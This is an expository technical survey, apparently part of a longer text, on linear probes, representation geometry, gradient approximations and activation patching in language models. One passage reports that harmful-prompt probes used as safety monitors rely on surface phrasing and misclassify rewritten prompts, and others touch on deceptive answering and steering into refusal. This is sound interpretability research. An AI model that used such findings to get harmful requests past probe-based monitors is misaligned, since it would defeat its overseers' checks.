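The explanation is the same as in the two-coordinate example. The plane where hidden states vary most contains 96% of the mean difference's length, compared with 47% of the probe direction's. The probe direction is closer to LDA's V⁻¹(μ_1 − μ_0). When the probe direction is decoded through the unembedding, the ten highest-scoring tokens are all forms of "as", because refusals usually begin "As of my knowledge cutoff". Decoding the mean difference gives a mix of these tokens and words such as "current" and "present". All the refused questions concerned events after the model's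 training cutoff, so the mean difference includes some of their subject matter.

Kazei also optimized a direction to raise the probability of refusal openings through the final normalization and unembedding. This direction is nearly a readout direction for a set of tokens, but its cosine similarity was only 0.25 with the mean difference and 0.22 with the probe. Under neural collapse, these directions would nearly coincide.

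### Probes that rely on something else

A probe can use anything that differs between the classes. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B's hidden states to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. The probes reached 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40, but each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset, with its own topics, wording and layout. When the researchers removed everything in the hidden states that was linearly predictable from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, roughly chance for three classes.

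This drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents reasoning types. Each reasoning type had its own dataset, so removing information about one necessarily removed information about the other, and accuracy would have fallen even if the model did represent reasoning types. A better test would put several kinds of reasoning in the same format.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of test on probes for harmful prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the datasets used in training, but a simple classifier that counts short word sequences also scored above 95% in most cases. The researchers then had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8–37% of the new prompts as harmless. They classified 83–100% as harmless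 after a further rewrite that also changed the form, so they had evidently relied heavily on how a request was phrased.

On harmful prompts from new datasets, the probes' accuracy ranged from 0% to 43%. Each of these test sets contained only harmful prompts, so a misplaced threshold could explain part of the drop even if the probes still tended to score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones. Reporting AUC on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts would distinguish a misplaced threshold from a failure to rank harmful prompts higher.

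Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure what a probe can achieve without the information of interest. In a control task for word properties, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a control probe can still do well by memorizing the labels of words that appear in both training and test data. Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control probe's score.

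A probe's control should test for the specific shortcut the probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether probes that predict success only detect how far along a chain of reasoning a state comes from. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. Probes using the real labels had an average AUC 0.28 higher than this control on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 higher on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their performance.

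Kazei compares each probe with the best of four baselines that use only the question's text and basic facts about it, such as its subject area. A probe for whether a question concerned events after the training cutoff was 98.2% accurate, but the text alone gave 95.2%, largely because the questions mention years. Probes that distinguished refusals from wrong answers beat the best baseline by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, and 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, the last of which is within the variation between test splits. For correctness, the lead on Qwen was at most 3 points, which fits Kazei's argument that models need not encode correctness. But models can encode it, as Llama's correctness probe beat the baseline by 24.9 points on another set of factual questions.

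Other probes have passed similar tests. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for three text baselines. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applied the word-sequence test of Wang, Wei and colleagues to probes that predict when a safety classifier is wrong. In all six settings, the hidden-state probes caught at least 21.6 percentage points more of the unsafe items the classifier had missed.

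A probe that passes its controls may still not transfer. A nationality probe in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) was 97% accurate, compared with 50% with shuffled labels and 37% for a text baseline. When the training and test prompts came from different families, accuracy ranged from 59% to 93%.

### A direction can change meaning during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression to predict whether a "Yes" or "No" answer to a question was factually correct, using Gemma 3 27B's hidden states at the answer word. The probe cleanly separated correct from incorrect answers to new questions. The researchers then added an exchange in which the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers. After a few turns, incorrect answers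 scored higher than correct ones. In the training data, the factually correct answer had always been the one the model was supposed to give.

The researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data so that the probe would learn a direction that works in both ordinary and opposite-day contexts. They then replayed two conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The probe's scores for general questions stayed roughly stable, but for questions related to the conversation, incorrect answers came to score higher than correct ones. A conversation that Gemma itself took part in had a similar effect, while a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker one.

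The model may represent different claims as true when it plays a different role, or the direction may encode which answer fits the conversation. In both cases, a probe validated on short prompts can be wrong in a long conversation, and spot checks with general-knowledge questions won't reveal the error.

### Decisions that no single hyperplane can separate

Opposite day also illustrates a problem that no choice of w can solve. Let a be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let b be 1 for normal instructions and −1 for reversed ones. The model should say "yes" when a and b agree:

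| a | b | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | yes |
| 1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | 1 | no |

This is the XOR (exclusive or) pattern from the invented network described earlier. Suppose a linear score w_1a + w_2b + c were positive for both "yes" points and negative for both "no" points. The scores of the two "yes" points add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The scores of the two "no" points also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. Since c cannot be both, no such score exists, and the best line classifies three of the four points correctly.

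A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, as *Excess Separability* (2026) stresses. A more flexible probe could compute the product ab itself, but a probe that is flexible enough can recover anything computable from the input, whether or not the network has computed it.

Some features need several dimensions for other reasons. If the days of the week lie in order around a circle, a line in the circle's plane can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days, but not Monday and Thursday. Lee and colleagues also list models that arrange numbers in a spiral and a recurrent network that represents token positions as concentric shells.

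### How a linear truth direction can arise

Factual truth has the same XOR structure. "Paris" is correct for France and "Rome" for Italy, while the swapped pairs are false. If the hidden state is just the sum of a country vector and a city vector, every linear score has the form f(country) + g(city). The two true pairs then have the same total score as the two false pairs, so no threshold can separate the true pairs from the false ones.

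Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how a one-layer transformer can get around this, and why training might favour it. Their training text consists of a subject and its attribute, then a second subject and attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that detects a false first pair knows not to rely on its memory for the second. With very many possible attributes, this reduces the loss on the last token by

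−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

which is largest when ρ is one half.

The model detects a mismatch by comparing what it has memorized with what it reads. For subject x and attribute y, attention adds a multiple of

z = −α_1 e(x) + α_2 e(subject of y) + β_1 u(attribute of x) − β_2 u(y)

where the e and u vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the coefficients are positive. For a true pair the subject of y is x, so the terms partly cancel. This makes the squared length of z smaller than for a false pair by 2α_1α_2 + 2β_1β_2.

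Normalization divides the state by its length, which turns this difference in length into a linear feature. Suppose, for simplicity, that all four coefficients are 1 and the state is z plus a fixed component of size 1. A true pair has z = 0, so its state has length 1 and the fixed component stays at 1. A false pair has a state of length √5, so the fixed component shrinks to about 0.45. A threshold on this component therefore separates true pairs from false ones. For the full model, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear separator exists at the attribute token with normalization but not without it. In training, the network memorized the facts quickly and developed the linear separation only later.

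Some evidence suggests that real text provides the same incentive. Annotators marked about 2.1% of event mentions in news articles as certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. These labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so they measure false claims only indirectly. Also, "true" in the toy model means only the attribute that most often follows a subject in training, so a common misconception would count as true.

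### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers often cite truth directions in support of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in their hidden states. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all features a network uses, from a weak form that covers only some of them.

The best argument for the strong form is that linear directions suit the architecture. Networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which can read a direction with one dot product. Normalization also favours storing information in directions because it discards overall length. Space isn't a serious constraint either, since Garg and colleagues proved that the number of linearly accessible features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, provided that few are active at once. But circular and concentric representations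 are direct counterexamples, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form almost certainly false for transformer language models. A defender could count each coordinate of the circle as a separate feature, but these would no longer be recognizable concepts such as "Tuesday".

Plenty of evidence supports the weak form. Linear probes or interventions have worked for sentiment, political perspective, geographic location and refusal, among others. The main objection is that the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because it claims only that some features are linear, and any feature that fails the test may not be one of them. Successes also don't carry over reliably to new data. Vector addition with GloVe, an older set of word vectors, solved 75% of one collection of analogies but under 30% of a larger one.

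Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing one claim at a time and specifying the model, layer, feature, dataset and acceptable error. For example, "A linear probe at layer 20 of this model predicts refusal on these prompts with at most 5% errors" is specific enough to be proven false. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as equivalent.

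### Decodable information and information in use

Even a well-specified claim of this kind covers only how the network turns an input into a hidden state. Whether later layers use the information is a separate question, often with a different answer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, but changing the state along a related direction had its largest effect at layer 5. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) often recovered a concept's broader category from Qwen3 14B's hidden states, but the directions it found only weakly controlled the model's word predictions.

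Reblitz-Richardson found a similar gap for refusal. A probe for moral content was 100% accurate at every OLMo-3 checkpoint tested, from early pretraining to the final model. But when Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the hidden state between matched requests, about three quarters of the influence on refusal came from outside the directions that encoded moral content. Deleting the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero but changed moral judgments by only about two percentage points.

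In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B when the model was told to answer deceptively. They split the hidden state into thousands of learned features and ranked them twice, once by alignment with the probe's weights and once by the gradient of the logit difference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features.

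Part of that gap comes from how the features were selected, because the gradient ranking favours features that affect the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the data and removed 28 of them on the other half, the flip rates were 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The probe-only features still had some effect, so a probe direction can mix information that the model uses with information that it barely uses. Such a probe can still be useful for predicting the decision, as long as the barely used information continues to vary with the decision.

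## How far a first-order approximation holds around one hidden state

A gradient describes the effect of an infinitely small change, but interventions are finite. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the gradient of the logit difference and then removed them. Each removal moved the hidden state some distance, and the gradient could change over that distance. Taylor's theorem bounds the error of a prediction made from the gradient.

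Let m(h) be the logit difference as a function of one hidden state h at an earlier layer, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, and let d be the step added to h. Then

m(h + d) = m(h) + ∇m(h)·d + R
|R| ≤ ½ K ‖d‖²

Here ∇m(h) is the gradient at h, ‖d‖ is the length of the step, and R is the remainder that the first-order prediction leaves out. K is the maximum curvature, measured as the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian anywhere on the straight line from h to h + d. *Rewriting or Reweighting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar local approximation, without the remainder, by treating the log-odds of a behaviour such as sycophancy as a linear function of the model's internal state.

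The bound follows from walking along the step. Write g(t) = m(h + td), with t running from 0 to 1. The second derivative g″(t) is at most K‖d‖² in size, and the remainder is a weighted sum of it:

R = ∫ (1 − t) g″(t) dt

The weights 1 − t add up to one half. Curvature near the start gets the most weight because a change in slope there affects the rest of the path.

Suppose the gradient has length 0.5 and K is 0.02. A step of length 1 along the gradient should change m by 0.5, with an error of at most 0.01. For a step of length 10, the predicted change is 5 and the error is at most 1. For a step of length 50, the predicted change and the maximum error are both 25, so m is no longer guaranteed to change in the predicted direction.

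The RMSNorm example shows the error growing. At the state (2, 1), the logit difference is 0.76 and its gradient is about (0.20, −0.40). The step to (3, 3) is d = (1, 2), and the predictions along it are:

| Fraction of the step | Predicted m | True m | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.607 | 0.628 | 0.020 |
| ½ | 0.455 | 0.530 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.152 | 0.400 | 0.248 |

Halving the step cuts the error to a little over a quarter of its original size. The curvature along this line is highest at the start, at about 0.14, and the squared length of the step is 5, so the error bound for the full step is 0.35.

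In a real model K is unknown, because it depends on the largest curvature anywhere on the line, and only the curvature at h is feasible to compute. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a finite bound, though not necessarily a small one, exists near a state: smooth activation functions, normalization divisors that stay away from zero, and finite attention probabilities.

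### The same length in different directions

A step's length means little unless it is compared with the length of the hidden state. Hidden states at layer 1 of GPT-2 small typically have a length of about 56 (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*). A step of length 0.5 is less than 1% of that length, but it could be relatively large in a model with shorter hidden states.

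Direction matters more. To first order, m changes by ‖∇m‖‖d‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the step and the gradient. The effect on the output probabilities follows from this. If the two answers have probabilities p and 1 − p, the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities (a standard measure of how much a distribution has changed) is approximately

½ p(1 − p) (∇m·d)²

To first order, a single yes-or-no decision is sensitive to only one direction at each hidden state, the gradient. For a step perpendicular to the gradient, the predicted first-order change is zero, so any change comes from the remainder. Such a step can still flip the answer if it is long enough for the gradient to change along it.

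Mudarisov and colleagues extend this calculation to the whole vocabulary, which gives a matrix whose top eigenvectors are the most sensitive directions. When they moved hidden states the same distance along those directions and along the remaining ones, the KL divergence was orders of magnitude larger along the sensitive directions at almost every layer, and the gap usually widened towards the output. The effective number of sensitive directions grew with depth but stayed far below the dimension of the hidden state.

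They also tested predictions of the change in loss. Adding their quadratic term barely changed the linear prediction, which suggests that first-order prediction was adequate for the steps they tried. However, that term includes the curvature of the softmax but not of the layers, so the test provides little evidence about the layers' contribution to K.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, varied by a factor of up to about 70 between directions. Sensitivity to weight changes also depends on direction. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) constructed directions in which the weights of a small ReLU network could move about 300 times as far as in generic directions before the outputs changed noticeably. A single safe step size for a layer would therefore be far too small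 in some directions and much too large in others.

### Networks made of linear pieces

A ReLU unit outputs its input if positive, and zero otherwise. A network of only linear layers and ReLU units is exactly linear (apart from a constant) as long as no unit switches on or off. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) defines a linear region as a connected set of inputs with no switching point inside it, so each region has one on/off pattern. Neighbouring regions occasionally share the same linear function, for instance when a whole layer outputs zero in both.

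Inside a region the remainder is exactly zero, but the next region can have a completely different slope. Take a one-dimensional case:

m(h) = 2 − h + 3·ReLU(h − 1)

At h = 0 the slope is −1, so the first-order approximation predicts that m reaches zero at h = 2. But the unit switches on at h = 1, which changes the slope to +2, so m(2) is 3. The error is the change in slope (3) times the distance past h = 1 (1). The curvature at h = 0 is zero, so it can't be used to predict this error. Taylor's error bound doesn't apply either, because the second derivative does not exist at h = 1.

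The distance to the nearest switch is easy to compute. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) gives it as

distance = min over units of |z(h)| / ‖∇z(h)‖

where z(h) is the unit's input, including its bias. The formula is exact because every slope stays constant until the first unit switches. A unit with z = 0.3 and a gradient of length 2 switches after a distance of 0.15, well before one with z = 0.1 and a gradient of length 0.2, which needs 0.5.

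These distances tend to be short. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in a network with random initial weights, the average distance to the nearest boundary is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. The number of regions along a line grows only linearly with the number of neurons, far slower than the exponential growth possible in theory. In the small networks studied in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020), the average distance from data points to the nearest boundary first rose and then fell during training.

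*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) counted how many of the 4,864 gates in the last layer of the language model Qwen2-0.5B have opposite signs at the two ends of a path between prompts. Hundreds or thousands of them did. The gates are smooth, so a sign change is only a proxy for crossing a region boundary, but the count omits sign changes in all the other layers. Any step as long as the difference between two prompts would leave its starting region almost immediately.

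First-order prediction can stay accurate past the first boundary, though. One unit among thousands may barely change the slope of m, and changes in opposite directions can cancel. The error depends on how much the slope has changed overall, which the number of regions does not measure.

Lanzillotta and Hofmann split a network's response to a weight change exactly into a first-order term, higher-order terms with every unit's slope frozen, and a remainder from changes in those slopes. The higher-order terms account for most of the nonlinearity, because changes in different layers multiply each other. A ReLU network with frozen slopes is linear in a given hidden state, so when only that state changes, the higher-order terms are zero and all the error in the first-order approximation comes from units that switch on or off.

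### Smooth networks that saturate

Most current transformers use smooth activation functions, and the softmax that turns attention scores into weights is also smooth, so Taylor's theorem applies. But smooth functions can saturate. When one attention score is far above the others, its weight is close to 1, and a small change in the scores has almost no effect. A larger change can shift the weight to another token.

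Suppose the logit difference along a path from t = 0 to t = 1 is

m(t) = −3·tanh(10(t − 0.5))

The function stays close to +3 for the first third of the path, falls steeply around the middle, and stays close to −3 for the last third. The slope at t = 0 is about −0.005, so the first-order prediction for the far end is 2.99, while the true value is −3.00.

Adding the curvature at the starting point, about −0.11, hardly helps: it lowers the prediction to 2.94. The largest curvature on the path is about 231, so Taylor's bound on the error is 115. The actual error is 6, so the bound is correct but too loose to be useful.

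A gradient taken on a flat stretch underestimates a finite change because the slope there barely reflects the drop further along. In the middle of the drop the slope is −30, so a gradient taken there overestimates the change, predicting −15 for t = 1, five times the true value.

### Stable regions around real hidden states

Hidden states of trained language models often sit on flat stretches like these. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, described such plateaus in GPT-2, and Janiak and colleagues then mapped them in the OLMo and Qwen2 families. They took the hidden state at the last token after the first layer for two prompts, A and B, and ran prompt A with mixtures of the two:

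h(α) = h_A + α(h_B − h_A)

The experiment measured how far the final hidden state moved at 50 values of α between 0 and 1. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". For pairs like this, as α increased, the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve. For similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear.

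Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. A path between dissimilar prompts appears to cross only one boundary between stable regions, even though hundreds or thousands of gates switch along the way. The jumps get sharper with model size and training, and models with random weights show nearly straight curves. These patterns held for the median over 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. Starting from layer 7 instead of layer 1 gave a smoother curve, but a jump remained.

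Giglemiani and colleagues measured where the jump occurs in GPT-2 small by moving hidden states in steps of 0.5. When they moved a state towards another real hidden state, the response changed most steeply at step 41 on average, a distance of about 20.6, which is roughly half the typical distance between two states. The steepest change came at step 52 when they moved towards random points with the same mean and covariance. Heimersheim and Mendel had reported a similar difference between directions, but later said that baseline effects might explain much of it. Within a plateau, the response rises slowly and roughly linearly at first, so a first-order prediction can be accurate there and still fail to predict the jump at the edge.

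Later work extends the finding to more models. Janiak and colleagues had noted Gemma as an exception, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in six models in June 2026, including Gemma-2-9B. They rotated a hidden state towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the response passed a threshold. They then compared single concept directions, such as wealth or gender, with mixtures of two. They fitted an exponent p to the response:

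response = F(w_1|v_1|^p + w_2|v_2|^p)

where v_1 and v_2 are the components of the push along the two directions, w_1 and w_2 are their sensitivities, and F is any increasing function. For a linear network p would be 2, because the squared length of the output change is a quadratic function of the push. For concept directions the median was 2.3, while random directions gave about 2.0.

The difference is consistent but small in practice. If two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture has to be longer than a push along either one by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is about 1.05 at p = 2.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the difference as a sign that networks correct errors while preserving features, but they acknowledge that plateaus could reflect a more general robustness. The plateau matters much more for first-order prediction than this 5% difference.

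In October 2026, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues measured the derivative directly in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved a hidden state around a circle centred on the origin, keeping its length constant, and recorded how fast the output of a block of layers changed. The speed usually peaked between two real hidden states, and they call this peak a velocity barrier. Paths between synthetic states with similar statistics generally lacked one. The height of the barrier separated real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUC between 0.938 and 0.996, depending on the model.

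Some of these regions match binary decisions. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found two low-speed basins along the direction between refusal and compliance, one containing hidden states from refusals and the other containing those from compliant answers. When they moved only the hidden state of the first reply token to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer. They illustrated this on only a handful of prompts. Their evidence is stronger for language, where they pushed English text towards Chinese. On a new kind of text, 6.6% of outputs were still not Chinese when they placed each state at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed step and 3.9% for the best possible choice of step for each state.

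### Nearly linear layers, sharply nonlinear networks

Other studies report that language models respond almost linearly. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) found that a linear approximation describes single transformer blocks well, and that a block's Jacobians at different hidden states are strongly correlated. Some of that correlation may arise because each Jacobian includes the identity matrix from the residual connection. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found that the size of a disturbance in the middle layers grew with the size of the initial disturbance to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where an exactly linear response would give 1. This exponent describes only the disturbance's size, not its direction, and sufficiently small disturbances inside a stable region would give the same exponent.

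Nearly linear layers can still add up to a sharply nonlinear network. Suppose each layer of an invented network replaces a number x with

x + 0.2(x − x³)

For x between −1 and 1, one layer changes x by less than 0.08, and it leaves 1 and −1 unchanged. But the slope of one layer is 0.6 at x = 1 and 1.2 at x = 0, and slopes multiply from layer to layer, so after ten layers they are about 0.006 and 6.2. The first-order approximation around x = 1 then gives an output of 0.99 at x = −1, where the true output is −1.

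Plateaus in GPT-2 Large grow in a similar way. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, recorded the path between two prompts at every layer and found that each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary. The plateaus disappeared when the feed-forward outputs were held constant along the path, but changed little when the attention outputs were. A version of the model without LayerNorm still had plateaus. At the boundary, the Jacobians of the feed-forward blocks grew sharply and more of their units switched sign, which links the smooth and piecewise-linear descriptions. A gradient taken many layers before the output therefore needs more checking than one taken near the end.

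A slope measured on one prompt can also fail to hold on another. In *Shared relations, specific choices* (November 2026), Shu studied prompts that state two facts, such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", and then ask about one of them. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the same vector at the same strength had opposite effects on the choice in two prompt formats. Shu attributes the sign of the effect to differences in later layers' sensitivity across combinations of facts and question. If the sensitivity were the same for every combination, the shared vector would have no first-order effect on which entity's attribute the model selects. The two formats also used different answer words, orange and purple in one and red and blue in the other, so part of the reversal may come from the readout rather than the hidden state.

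### Exact linear maps for a single input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, makes a claim that seems to contradict the evidence for plateaus. For a given prompt, Golden holds three things at their current values: the attention weights, the normalization divisors and the gates in the feed-forward blocks. What remains is linear in the token vectors x_1, …, x_k that enter the network. Multiplying them by the resulting matrices reproduces the model's last hidden state y:

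y = M_1x_1 + M_2x_2 + … + M_kx_k

The relative error is about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and one part in a thousand in 16-bit. Golden tested models from six families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

The error is small because the matrices describe the same arithmetic in a different order. For example, if the earlier function f(x) = x² is written as x·x, freezing the first factor at x = 3 gives the linear map 3x. This map equals 9 at x = 3, which matches f exactly, but its slope is 3 and the true derivative is 6. At x = 3.1 the frozen map gives 9.3, which is 0.31 too low, while the first-order prediction was off by only 0.01.

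The same example shows why the ordinary Jacobian fails Golden's test. Multiplying the derivative by the input gives 6 × 3 = 18, not 9, because a first-order approximation also needs a constant term. Golden states that the ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce the output, and that the frozen one reproduces it only at the input where it was computed, not at nearby inputs.

For a gate g(x) that multiplies x, the frozen slope is g(x), while the true slope is g(x) + x·g′(x). The frozen map leaves out the effect of x on its own gate. For a sigmoid gate at x = 2, the frozen slope is 0.88 and the true slope is 1.09. Freezing the divisor of RMSNorm similarly leaves out the effect of the input on the divisor. In the example at the start of this section, the frozen map predicts no change for the step from (2, 1) to (3, 3), because the step is perpendicular to the readout direction, so it gives 0.76 when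 the true value is 0.40.

An exact match at one input is weak evidence of linearity, because for any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y, whatever the network does. Golden's matrices are more interesting because they come from the model's own weights. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main output directions decode to words such as "most", the model's prediction. They also divide a logit difference exactly among the input tokens. This division has the same limitation as direct logit attribution with a fixed scale, since changing a token would also change everything the method holds constant.

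The frozen map and the derivative agree if a network has only ReLU units and no bias terms. Each gate is then 0 or 1 and stays constant within a region, so freezing the gates introduces no error and the matrix holds for the whole region.

### The interpolation test

The most direct way to find out how far a first-order approximation holds is to compare it with the model along the path of interest, which takes one backward pass and a few dozen forward passes.

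1. Choose a starting state h_A and an end state h_B, at the same layer and token position. The end state can come from another prompt or from a planned intervention.
2. Compute m and its gradient at h_A. The predicted logit difference at fraction α of the way is m(h_A) + α∇m(h_A)·(h_B − h_A).
3. For about 50 values of α between 0 and 1, replace the hidden state with h_A + α(h_B − h_A), run the remaining layers, and record the true logit difference.
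4. Plot both curves, and find the first α at which they differ by more than a tolerance fixed in advance, such as 10% of the true change over the whole path.
5. Repeat the test from h_B back to h_A, and on many pairs.

For the tanh curve above, the true change over the path is 6 and the tolerance is 0.6. The approximation's error exceeds this tolerance at α ≈ 0.39, before the answer flips at α = 0.5. If the two states were 40 apart and had a length of 56, which is typical at layer 1 of GPT-2 small, the approximation would hold for a distance of about 16, or 28% of the state's length. Reporting α, the distance, and the percentage makes the result comparable across layers and models.

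A straight path from h_A to h_B can distort the result because it changes the state's length as well as its direction. For example, the midpoint between two perpendicular states of equal length is only 71% as long as either of them. Shinkle and Heimersheim avoid this by following an arc and adjusting the length gradually. On an arc, the prediction has to use the direction in which the arc leaves h_A instead of h_B − h_A.

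At the end of the path, where α = 1, m can differ from the logit difference in an ordinary run of prompt B, because replacing one state in prompt A with a state from prompt B doesn't recreate prompt B if the earlier tokens differ. Prompts that share everything except the last token, as in the street example, avoid this problem.

The results should include the spread across pairs as well as the average curve. If every pair has a sharp jump but at a different α, the average is a gentle slope that resembles a linear response. The median and quartiles of the parting point, along with a few individual curves, show whether the gradient predicts the response well for most inputs or only for some.

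## Estimating the effect of replacing an activation

The interpolation test checks a first-order prediction along one path. Finding which parts of a network drive a decision means checking thousands of paths, one for each attention head or neuron at each token position. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects along all these paths at once, but some of its estimates are badly wrong.

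### Activation patching and its cost

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one detail. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses a pair from the indirect-object task. One prompt ends in "John gave the bag to" (answer "Mary") and the other in "Mary gave the bag to" (answer "John"). The researcher runs GPT-2 small on the first prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the second prompt, replacing one activation with the stored one from the first run. The activation's effect is the resulting change in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

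Replacing the whole residual stream at one position shows where the network stores the relevant information. In early layers, replacing it changes the answer only at the repeated name, because no other token differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last token.

The direction of copying affects the result. Suppose either of two heads can supply the right name on its own. Copying one head's output from the correct run into the other run has a large effect, which shows that the head is sufficient. Copying in the opposite direction has no effect, because the second head still supplies the name. If the network instead needs both heads, copying one head's output from the correct run into the other run has no effect, but copying in the opposite direction has a large effect.

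With a symmetric pair of prompts, a patch can also look half successful without restoring anything. If the logit difference is −3 in one run and 3 in the other, a patch that removes all information about the names gives 0, half the full change. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) compares metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt because researchers had not agreed on either. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also discusses pitfalls in the choice of metric.

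Measuring the effect of each replacement takes a separate forward pass. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Testing every neuron takes far more, because models have many more neurons than heads. *AtP\** (Kramár et al., 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B.

### One backward pass for every component

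Let a be a component's activation in the run that the patch changes, a′ its value in the other run, and δ = a′ − a. Treat the logit difference m as a function of this activation alone. The real effect and its first-order estimate are

real effect = m(a + δ) − m(a)
A = ∇m(a)·δ

For example, if δ = (−0.5, 2) and the gradient is (0.4, 0.3), then A = −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4.

Backpropagation computes the gradient for every activation in a single backward pass. Attribution patching therefore needs two forward passes, to get a and a′, and one backward pass, however many components there are. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so Nanda estimates a speedup of about 30,000 times for the GPT-2 XL example.

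The estimates also add within a layer, so an attention layer's estimate is the sum of its heads' estimates, and a head's estimate is the sum of its estimates at each position. Estimates for heads in different layers don't add this way, because part of the earlier head's effect may pass through the later one. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging over prompts, so that a component's positive effects on some prompts don't cancel its negative effects on others.

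### Logit difference or log probability

Many studies measure the log probability of the correct token instead of a logit difference, and this can change which components look important. The log probability of "yes" is

log P(yes) = z_yes − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

and its gradient with respect to the normalized last hidden state is w_yes − Σ_j p_j w_j, where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The gradient of the logit difference is w_yes − w_no.

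Suppose "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 10%, and a patch raises both logits by 1. The logit difference doesn't change. The first-order estimate of the change in log P(yes) is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the actual change is 0.70. A component that recognizes the prompt as a yes-or-no question could have this effect without favouring either answer.

Log probability also saturates. If "yes" already has a probability of 99% and a patch lowers its logit by 10, the gradient estimate of the change in log P(yes) is −0.1, but the actual change is −5.4. The logit difference falls by 10, and the softmax adds no error to its estimate.

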